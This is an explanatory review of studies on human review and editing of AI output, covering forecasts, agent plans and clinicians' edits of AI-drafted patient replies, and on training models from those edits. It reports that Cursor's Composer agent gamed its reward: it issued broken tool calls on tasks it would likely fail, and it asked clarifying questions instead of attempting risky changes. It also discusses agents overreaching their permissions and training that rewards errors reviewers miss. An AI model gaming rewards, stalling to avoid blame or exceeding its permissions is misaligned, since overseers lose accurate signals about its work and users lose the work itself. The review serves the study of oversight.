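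An agent also needs to distinguish a lasting preference from a one-off change. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system that summarises users' edits to plans, actions and emails. For emails, it is instructed to learn only from changes to format and style, not from changes to content such as specific dates. A purchasing agent could not use this rule, because most of what it needs to learn is content.

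Follow-up messages in a chat, such as a request for clarification, resemble indirect edits. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for this kind of feedback in two collections of chat logs and tested whether its content could improve a model. The content helped on a test of short questions but not on one of longer, more complex questions.

More recent work changes the model itself instead of its instructions. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on 20,000 edited summaries and, separately, 10,000 edited emails. Another AI model played the user, either as a thorough editor that applied every hidden preference or as a partial editor that applied only some of them each time. The researchers then had the thorough editor revise 200 new drafts. The table shows the average number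 of word changes divided by draft length, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited version | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited version to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
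| Switch between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation worked fairly well for summaries when the edits were thorough, but partial edits barely helped, because the model learned to copy half-finished work. The second method, the "improvement" reading, assumes only that the edited version is better than the original. It worked better with partial edits, but with thorough edits of summaries it did worse than no training. Combining the two methods produced by far the best summaries, though not consistently the best emails. The last method, which used the edits it received during the test to choose between models, had the smallest worst-case gap from the best result.

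The theory behind these methods assumes that users are more likely to edit a worse response into a better one than the reverse. A manager with a mistaken belief about disinfectant would violate that assumption. The experiment didn't test such a case, since its simulated users knew exactly what they wanted.

### Right proposals or undisturbed ones

Both Gao and colleagues and Misra and colleagues count fewer edits as success. An agent can reduce edits by making better proposals, but also by making errors that reviewers tend to miss. If the manager checks quantities but never budget codes, this kind of training doesn't reward the agent for getting the codes right. It could even produce an agent that anticipates how its proposals will be edited, as the formal models assume, without anyone intending it.

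Companies already train on whether users accept a model's work. Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab that suggests changes as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model does best to show nothing when p is below 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones. These figures do not show whether the accepted code was more correct.

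Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to avoid penalties in ways its developers had not intended. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they at first left invalid tool calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by issuing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky code changes, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The developers noticed these problems and corrected the training. In a comparison on real users, training made Composer's changes 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Whether a change stays in the code is better evidence than a single click, although changes with unnoticed bugs can also stay.

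*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether training on edits makes output more correct. The researchers first examined 30,000 patient visits for which a commercial AI system had drafted the clinical notes. They estimate that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited had at least one change that was unsupported by the information the AI had received. The change may well be true, since a clinician may know a test result that nobody mentioned in the recorded conversation. But a model that learns to imitate such changes may start inventing test results. Likewise, if the manager orders extra gloves because a colleague mentioned a vaccination drive, the agent may learn to add extra gloves for no reason.

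The real edits were confidential, so the researchers simulated some for a public set of 5,821 hospital admissions. Three small AI models drafted summaries of each patient's stay, and GPT-5.5 revised the drafts to match what the clinician had written. The researchers then trained each model on its own revised drafts. The new summaries were scored from 0 to 1 on how well they matched the clinicians' medical terms, and from 1 to 5 on their accuracy against the patient's earlier notes.

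| Model | Match with clinicians, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.23 → 0.36 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 → 0.38 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.36 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

After training, all three models wrote summaries that looked more like the clinicians' but had less support in the records. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions and judged the untrained model's summary better supported in eight. This is good evidence that training on raw edits can make output less reliable even as it gets closer to what reviewers write. The study does not test what happens when reviewers miss errors, because GPT-5.5 had the clinician's own summary to work from.

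Filtering the edits fixed most of the problem. GPT-5.5 compared each edit with the patient's notes, and the researchers undid the medical changes it flagged as unsupported. Models trained on the remaining edits still matched the clinicians better than before, with little or no loss of accuracy. The nurse practitioners found the trained models' summaries at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine of the ten admissions. However, the filter's results matched clinicians' judgments on only 78% of a sample of edits to Gemma's drafts. The filter also checks only what the reviewer changed, so any error the reviewer missed stays in the training data.

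## Experiments in which people adjust forecasts and agent plans

The formal models and much of the research on learning from edits used idealised or simulated reviewers. Real people are less reliable. In experiments, they were more willing to use a system if they could adjust its output, but many of their changes made good output worse, and they missed many faults.

### Adjusting a forecast

People often prefer their own judgment to a forecasting formula once they know that the formula makes mistakes, even if their own mistakes are larger. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied this reluctance in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They suspected that people would accept an imperfect formula if they could correct it.

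In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardised maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as their favourite subject and their family's economic status. A statistical model also predicted the ranks from these facts, and participants knew that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy.

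The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The first group chose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. The second had the same choice, except that those who chose the model could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles. In the third, those who chose the model could change 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount. People in these three groups made one choice for all 20 students before they started, and anyone who rejected the model worked without seeing its forecasts. The fourth group saw every forecast and could enter any number, without having to choose beforehand.

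| Changes allowed | Share who chose the model | Average change by those who used it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | None |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 4.7 percentiles |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% | 5.3 percentiles |
| Any change to all 20 | No choice | 8.2 percentiles |

People were more than twice as likely to choose the model when they could adjust its forecasts. The group that could make no changes had larger errors than each of the other three groups and earned smaller bonuses. This was because more of its members relied on their own judgment, which was less accurate than the model, and not because they were worse forecasters.

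People did not use all the freedom they had. In an earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues, those who could change ten forecasts changed 8.5 on average. People who could adjust the model's forecasts freely still stayed fairly close to them, differing by 8.2 percentiles, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing the model's numbers. Starting from the model's number seems to have prevented very large errors, since nobody who could adjust freely had an average error above 28 percentiles.

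The same tendency to follow the machine's answer does harm when the answer is wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system, and incorrect advice affected their judgments.

In a second study, with 816 online participants, Dietvorst and colleagues tested how much freedom to adjust a model's forecasts people need before they will choose the model. Among participants who could not adjust the forecasts, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% among those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. All three groups that could adjust the forecasts were more accurate than the group that could not.

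In a third study, 818 people made two rounds of forecasts and learned their results in between. Those who had adjusted the model's forecasts in the first round were more satisfied, had a higher opinion of the model and were more likely to choose it again. People who could adjust forecasts by at most 10 percentiles in the first round did better in the second than those who could adjust them without limit.

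A tight limit on changes therefore gets people to use the model and keeps them from making its output much worse, but it also keeps them from correcting large errors. If the clinic's manager could change any quantity by at most 10%, the manager could reduce the order for 40 cases of gloves only to 36.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found a similar effect with 280 people who forecast hourly bike rentals. The model was off by about 80 bikes on average. 51% of people chose to use it when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 74% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes. Showing some participants graphs of how the model reached its forecasts did not significantly change how many chose it.

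Sixty-eight of the 280 participants beat the model, and all but one of those 68 had seen its forecasts. About 165 participants could both see and change the forecasts, so roughly four in ten of them beat the model. That rate is much higher than for people who forecast alone, but most of those who could edit the forecasts would have done at least as well by leaving them unchanged.

### When adjustment raises or lowers accuracy

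In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the same student forecasts and reached a less favourable result. Their 292 participants, many of them students at a technical university in Zurich, chose between a forecast from the model and one from another person. They knew that the two sources were equally accurate on average. The two forecasts for any given student differed by at most 2 percentiles.

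One group had to use their chosen forecast unchanged, while the other could change it without limit. The option to change forecasts raised the share of choices that went to the model from 66% to 73%. It also raised the average error from 17.4 percentiles to 18.0, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Participants with this option changed 63% of the forecasts and were more confident in the results than those without it.

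The two experiments' results are compatible because people had different alternatives to using the model. In the experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who declined the model had to forecast alone, which usually led to much larger errors. In the Zurich experiment, they received another person's forecast, which was as good as the model's. Greater use of the model could therefore improve accuracy only in the first experiment, while bad edits could reduce it in both.

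For example, suppose the model misses by 17.5 percentiles, people who edit its forecasts miss by 18, and people who forecast alone miss by 25. If 32% accept a model they cannot change, the average error is

0.32 × 17.5 + 0.68 × 25 = 22.6.

If 76% accept a model they can edit, it is

0.76 × 18 + 0.24 × 25 = 19.7.

Here the edits make the model's forecasts slightly worse, but the group is still more accurate overall because fewer people forecast without the model. If everyone had to use the model, allowing edits would raise the error from 17.5 to 18.

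Likewise, an edit button at the clinic may be worthwhile even if some of the edits are poor, provided that a manager who distrusts the purchasing agent would otherwise go back to writing orders by hand. If the clinic will use the agent whatever the manager thinks of it, the button is worthwhile only if the edits improve the orders.

Sele and Chugunova also found that people were slightly less likely to change the worst forecasts than the others. Participants changed 60% of the forecasts that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the rest. When they did change a forecast, they moved the worst ones by less (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the rest). The researchers conclude that human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake".

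That conclusion may not extend to more visible mistakes. The participants had the same nine facts as the model and got no feedback. When a forecast was very wrong, it was often because the student had done unusually well or badly for someone with that profile, which nothing on the screen could show. The manager who sees 40 cases of gloves is in a better position because the manager knows the size of the cupboard, which the agent did not use. A later section covers company records of adjusted forecasts, which include more people with this kind of extra knowledge.

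Participants also showed a sign of automation bias. When they changed a forecast, they moved it further if they thought a person had made it than if they thought the model had, although the two forecasts were nearly identical.

### Editing an agent's plan

Unlike a single-number forecast, an agent's plan has many parts that depend on each other. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when people edit such plans. In the study, 248 online participants worked with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, with no real money involved.

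The agent first wrote a plan with numbered steps and sub-steps. It then turned each main step into one tool call. The researchers varied whether users could intervene at each stage, which gave four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could edit the plan, one could review the tool calls, one could do both, and one could do neither.

People who edited the plan could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. Those who reviewed tool calls could let a call go ahead, edit it indirectly by sending the agent written feedback, or edit it directly by choosing the tool and filling in its settings themselves.

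The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the plan covered the whole request and gave every detail the agent needed. They chose three tasks for which the agent's plan had a fault and three for which it was sound. The table shows the average scores and how often each group got a correct result.

| Task | Original plan score | Score after editing | Correct: no involvement | Correct: plan editing | Correct: tool-call review | Correct: both |
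|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

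In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, and since each step became a single tool call, the agent carried out only one. A user could fix this by splitting the step. Nobody got a correct result without plan editing, and only 10% to 13% did with it, because most people did not notice the fault or did not fix it. Reviewing the tool calls alone did not help, since users could not add a missing step once the agent had started.

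The plans for the last three tasks needed no changes, and editing made all of them worse on average. The damage was clearest in the alarm task, where correct results fell from 95% to 75% when users edited the plan and the agent then ran it without review. Editing also lowered the score of the TV repair plan, which was already faulty.

Editing gained 10 percentage points on the currency task, where the plan was faulty, and lost 20 on the alarm task, where the plan was sound. At those rates, the gains would offset the losses only if two-thirds of all plans had a fault like the one in the currency task. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones. A better agent would presumably write fewer faulty plans, so users would have less to fix and more good plans to spoil. But it might also cope better with a plan that a user had damaged.

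The scores may understate the harm, because He and colleagues excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans each.

### What people changed

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Together they used the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times. Deletions outnumbered additions and splits combined, even though half the plans were sound and the currency plan needed a split. This fits the suggestion from the research on edited AI responses that deleting is easier than writing.

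Some participants complained that the plans were far too detailed. They may have removed details that looked unnecessary but that the agent needed to fill in its tool calls. The delete button removed a step along with all its sub-steps, and participants asked for a way to undo their changes.

People who reviewed tool calls in this interface made 445 direct edits, in which they chose a tool and filled in its settings themselves. They sent written feedback less often, 254 times (91 before an action ran and 163 afterwards), even though typing an instruction sounds easier.

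Reviewing tool calls helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but when the agent had to pick an itinerary, it often chose one that did not match the request. Users who reviewed this choice raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%, though most still did not notice the mismatch.

In the experiment, 235 of the 717 runs with a top-scoring plan produced a wrong result. In 49% of these failures, the agent entered a wrong setting in a tool call, a mistake like ordering 40 cases instead of 4. In another 49%, it could not produce a valid call. Editing the plan could not have prevented most of these errors, because the plan already contained what the agent needed.

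The group that could both edit the plan and review the tool calls had the highest average, 56%, but this was not significantly better than the 54% for the group with no involvement. Involvement also required more mental effort and left people less confident in the outcome.

### Other agents and simulated users

He and colleagues compared human editing to no human involvement. Research on three other agents that share work with people has mostly made the same comparison. The first agent is Magentic-UI, whose editable plans are described in the first section. The second, *CowPilot* (2025), works in a web browser and can either complete a task alone or share it with the user. Feng, August and colleagues (2024) built the third, *Cocoa*, for scientific researchers. It puts the plan in a shared document where the person and the agent can each take on steps.

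*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in studies, all three systems performed better with human involvement than on their own. This conflicts somewhat with the weak overall effect in the plan-editing experiment. One possible reason is that these systems let a person help while the agent works, whereas users in that experiment could not return to the plan once execution had started.

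Mozannar and colleagues used AI models in place of people when they tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. One kind of simulated user was a more capable model than the agent, and the other was equally capable but had extra information about the task. Both could give feedback on the plan and answer the agent when it got stuck.

Experiments with the first kind of simulated user measure the value of better advice, while those with the second measure the value of knowledge the agent lacks. The second kind is closer to the clinic's manager, who knows how many gloves the clinic uses. But neither kind of simulated user has thirty other requests to approve that day, so a good result shows what editing can achieve when the reviewer is attentive.

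Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that the researchers who tried Cocoa spent most of their time inspecting output. They also cite Collaborative Gym, a test of agents that work with people. Collaboration improved results with both simulated and real users, but communication errors occurred in 65% of the cases with real users.

### The missing comparison with a veto

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned reviewers of an AI agent to either veto-only review or editing. The forecasting experiments come close, but participants accepted or rejected the model for a whole batch of forecasts before seeing them. A reviewer with a veto normally sees each proposal before deciding.

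In the plan-editing experiment by He and colleagues, participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. Among people who could not edit the plans, about 13% distrusted the three faulty ones, and about 13% distrusted the three sound ones. These answers suggest that a veto might have blocked sound plans about as often as faulty ones, if people had used it on every plan they distrusted.

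Their answers are only a rough guide, because nothing depended on them and some faulty plans worked. The credit card plan led to a correct result 78% of the time without user involvement, so trusting it was reasonable. But the currency plan never worked unless someone edited it, and at least 80% of the people who could not edit it trusted it.

People also approve many overreaching actions when prompted about each action separately. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's actions as it worked approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. In another group, which tested user-written permission policies, people approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached a prompt.

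Other recent trials vary how people accept or reject AI proposals. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), for example, mainly compares students who accept or reject AI writing suggestions one by one with students who must also justify each decision in writing.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of rejecting against editing. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. The workers believed an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them in order to control the errors. Half the workers only had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect. The other half also had to type in the right value for any figure they marked as incorrect.

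The researchers scored the last seven figures, of which four were wrong. Workers who had to supply the right value marked fewer figures as incorrect, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. They judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for the other group, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics and time spent.

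The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object, whether or not they had good reason to. At the clinic, the manager would make fewer needless changes to orders, but would also be more likely to let an order for 40 cases of gloves through, because correcting it would require looking up the right number.

The experiment's scores count whether workers marked a figure correctly, not whether the value they typed was right, so the comparison leaves out errors that workers introduced. Workers in the second group also could not reject a figure without replacing it, whereas an interface can offer both options. Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the work, so that one group judges the output and another corrects whatever the first group flags.

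The type of error mattered far more than the form of review. Workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors.

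### Finding the fault

People cannot veto or fix a fault they do not notice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined this problem in three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI on three tasks at once. They had all its tools for intervening, including editable plans and control of the browser, but 16 of 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer.

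Magentic-UI also asks for approval before some actions. Four of the 12 participants said they wanted to propose an alternative at that point instead of only accepting or rejecting the action.

The second study compared three summaries of an agent's finished work: a flowchart of its actions, a written explanation with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written explanation and 65% with the list. The tasks differed between the summaries, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

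Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. So did the plan behind the clinic's glove order.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the matching parts of the agent's record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the original. Half the answers were wrong.

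| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was 37 correct judgments out of 48 instead of 35. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the two extra correct judgments came from no longer rejecting any correct answers. Participants also found errors about 40 seconds faster, but with so few people this difference could be due to chance.

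More worryingly, when participants missed an error, they were more certain of their judgment with the new interface than with the old one. One cause may be the green ticks beside requirements that the agent had recorded as met. The researchers prepared these by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met.

Participants in this study could only judge whether a finished answer was correct. Three of them asked to change the requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on the changes. That would let a reviewer correct a wrong assumption, such as the number of boxes in a case of gloves, without working out every later step that depends on it.

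## Experiments in which clinicians edit AI drafts

Most people in the forecasting and planning experiments had no special knowledge of the task, but clinicians who edit AI-drafted replies to patients are experts, and they are responsible for what they send. Patients write to clinicians through a patient portal, a secure website linked to the medical record. In some hospitals, the record software now uses an AI model to draft a reply. The clinician can edit the draft or start with a blank page.

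### Errors that physicians left in

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites took part in a simulation with 18 patient messages and an AI draft for each. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child whose symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

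In each of the four faulty drafts, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the error, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, though one fixed all four.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, another four to eight must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer has checked the rest of the text. For example, a physician could shorten the advice about stomach viruses without considering whether the child had one.

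Physicians could catch the blood clot or the ketoacidosis only by thinking of a diagnosis that the draft did not mention. This may explain some of the misses, but physicians missed the misspelt medicine and the outdated vaccine advice about as often.

Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 70% that they were accurate and 90% that they were trustworthy. These opinions are understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no significant error, but a physician who is right that most drafts are safe may still be unable to identify the dangerous ones. According to Medical Economics, the researchers suspect that the many good drafts made the physicians less vigilant.

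All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the study cannot show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

### Typing a correction or asking for one

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared writing answers from scratch with editing AI drafts directly or indirectly. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Three different doctors answered each question: one wrote from scratch, one edited a GPT-4o draft by hand, and one typed instructions for the AI to revise its draft. This produced 432 answers.

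| | From scratch | Direct edit | Indirect edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the doctors changed | No draft | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time, all answers | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time, changed drafts only | No draft | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Average length of answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Direct editing nearly halved the average time, but only because the doctors left most drafts alone. When they did change a draft, it took about as long as writing an answer from scratch. (They may have changed the drafts for harder questions, which would also have taken longer than average to answer from scratch.)

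The doctors rated indirect editing the least demanding method, both mentally and physically, but it was the slowest way to change a draft. They gave 134 instructions for 51 answers, and two answers took seven instructions each. After each instruction, they had to check whether the AI had understood it. A doctor who disagreed with most of a draft sometimes typed out the whole answer as an instruction.

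Indirect editing felt easier partly because the AI handled linked changes. Doctors editing by hand had to find the right place for an added sentence, match the style of the rest, and correct a wrong detail everywhere the draft repeated it. Sharma and colleagues found grammatical mistakes, punctuation errors or informal phrasing in nine answers from the direct-editing condition, and none with indirect editing. All three doctors who did one session on their phones, where selecting and deleting text is awkward, preferred to give instructions there.

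However, the AI sometimes made the wrong change. When one doctor told it to remove the third sentence, it removed the second. Another asked it to remove everything from the mention of eating onwards, and it deleted two sentences too many. A third listed two sentences to remove, and it removed only one. The researchers found five such failures, equal to about 4% of the number of instructions. An unwanted deletion introduces an error that is easy to overlook, because the reader can't see the missing text. This interface showed deletions in red and kept earlier versions, which helped the doctors notice and reverse the failures.

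The failures do not seem to have made the final answers worse. Other doctors in the study, who did not know how each answer was produced, rated answers based on AI drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. Indirectly edited answers scored slightly better than directly edited ones, but only the difference in harmfulness was statistically significant. The answers written from scratch were only about a quarter as long as those based on AI drafts, which may explain part of their lower scores, at least for completeness.

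### What the doctors changed

The doctors made 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and 9 changes of wording or structure in the drafts they edited. The deletions mostly removed repetition and stock phrases, such as advice to consult a doctor. Deletions were also the most common change in the experiment on agents' plans.

Many of the other changes adapted a general answer to local conditions. The doctors replaced dollars with rupees, called the operation by its common name in India, and told patients to avoid sunlight and dust. Some changes fixed medical errors. One draft told patients not to eat for six hours before surgery, but cataract surgery typically needs only a local anaesthetic and two hours of fasting.

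Two doctors edited an AI draft that wrongly answered no to the question of whether surgeons put a needle in the eye. One doctor, editing directly, changed the answer to say that surgeons use needles for some steps. The other, editing indirectly, told the AI to remove the first sentence. This removed the false statement without adding the correct one, which can leave the patient without an answer.

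The doctors also left in advice they disagreed with. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left in the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

### Estimating how much editing a draft needs

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a study from Dartmouth College, estimated how much editing AI drafts would need by comparing them with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. A hospital would want such an estimate before asking busy clinicians to use a model's drafts.

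A small AI model, trained for the task, searches the draft for content that matches each sentence of the clinician's reply. A sentence with no match counts as an expected addition, because the clinician would have to write it. Any part of the draft that matches nothing in the reply counts as an expected deletion. The model's decisions agreed with those of human experts 96% of the time.

The comparison produces two shares. Precision (P) is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall (R) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers. The overall score combines them:

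F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

Suppose a clinician would write four sentences and the AI drafts ten, two of which match. Precision is 0.2, recall is 0.5 and the score is 0.29. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as the expected reduction in editing work, here 29%, if additions and deletions count equally.

The 29% saving is relative to editing a draft in which nothing is usable. With such a draft, the clinician would have to delete ten sentences and write four, which makes 14 changes. If two sentences match, the clinician deletes eight and writes two, which makes ten changes, or 29% fewer. A clinician starting from a blank page would make only four changes.

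The draft in this example saves the clinician from writing two sentences, but the clinician has to read, judge and delete eight others. If dealing with an unwanted sentence takes more than a quarter as long as writing one, starting from a blank page is faster. Longer drafts make this worse unless the clinician wants the extra text.

The table shows scores for three commercial or large open models on 100 partly synthetic messages. One prompt gave the models little guidance, and the other described eight themes that clinicians cover, such as empathy, symptom questions, and what to do if the patient gets worse.

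| Source of the draft | Basic prompt | Prompt with themes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Another clinician | 0.24 | No prompt |

The best result, 0.26, came from drafts with a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43, much like the ten-sentence example. Real messages may need more editing. On 300 of them, three small models that the hospital could run itself averaged 0.10 with the basic prompt and 0.14 after training. For privacy reasons, the researchers did not send real patient messages to the commercial models.

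The bottom row suggests that much of the editing is unrelated to AI errors. For that row, the researchers had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. The clinicians' replies scored no better than the best AI drafts. Newer models may write better replies, but clinicians will still need to edit them a lot unless the models learn what each clinician prefers.

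Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the small models with the basic prompt did so in 2%. The models were much more likely than clinicians to offer an assessment or a treatment plan. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and had constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some adjustment in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

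The score measures likely editing work, not patient harm. A draft that omitted ketoacidosis could score well because it might need only one more sentence, while a safe but wordy draft would score badly. The score also doesn't measure time, which the Dartmouth team plans to study next. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially once clinicians have to edit less than 30% of the content. Burdick says that if they have to edit 75%, editing may take more effort than writing from scratch.

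Clinicians expect some drafts to need less editing than others. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated draft replies to 51 patient messages without knowing the source of each draft. On a four-point scale of editing effort, drafts from the record-software company Epic averaged 2.38. Drafts from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1.46 and 1.41. This study, too, did not measure how long editing took.

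### How often clinicians use and edit drafts in practice

Biro and colleagues knew which drafts in their simulation were wrong, so they could tell when a clinician missed an error. Hospital records alone do not show this, because a draft that a clinician sent unchanged may have been right. Organisations can also detect missed errors by planting known errors in routine work, as a later section explains. But a simulation cannot show how often errors reach patients, which also depends on how many drafts contain errors and how many drafts clinicians use.

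Clinicians use few AI-drafted replies to patient messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven of them in live record systems. Average use in the pilots was no higher than 20%. In one pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. A later review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and also reports low use and a "near-universal need for clinician edits before sending".

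Rates of use are hard to compare between hospitals because studies measure them differently. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of drafts, but the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians at a Dutch hospital started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies. In more than half of those replies, less than about a tenth of the final text matched the draft, so clinicians made real use of it in only about a quarter of all replies.

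Clinicians who used AI drafts at the Dutch hospital saved almost no time. They finished writing sooner than clinicians who started with a blank page (74 seconds, compared with 88) but took longer to begin (53 seconds, compared with 34). Total times were 153 seconds with drafts and 157 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hu and colleagues also found no strong evidence of time savings in the pilots, although clinicians often felt that the drafts reduced their workload.

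Low use of drafts limits the harm from missed errors. For example, if clinicians use 20% of drafts and miss two-thirds of the errors in them, about 13 of every 100 faulty drafts would reach a patient uncorrected. The number would be lower if clinicians avoided faulty drafts, and higher if they came to rely on drafts more.

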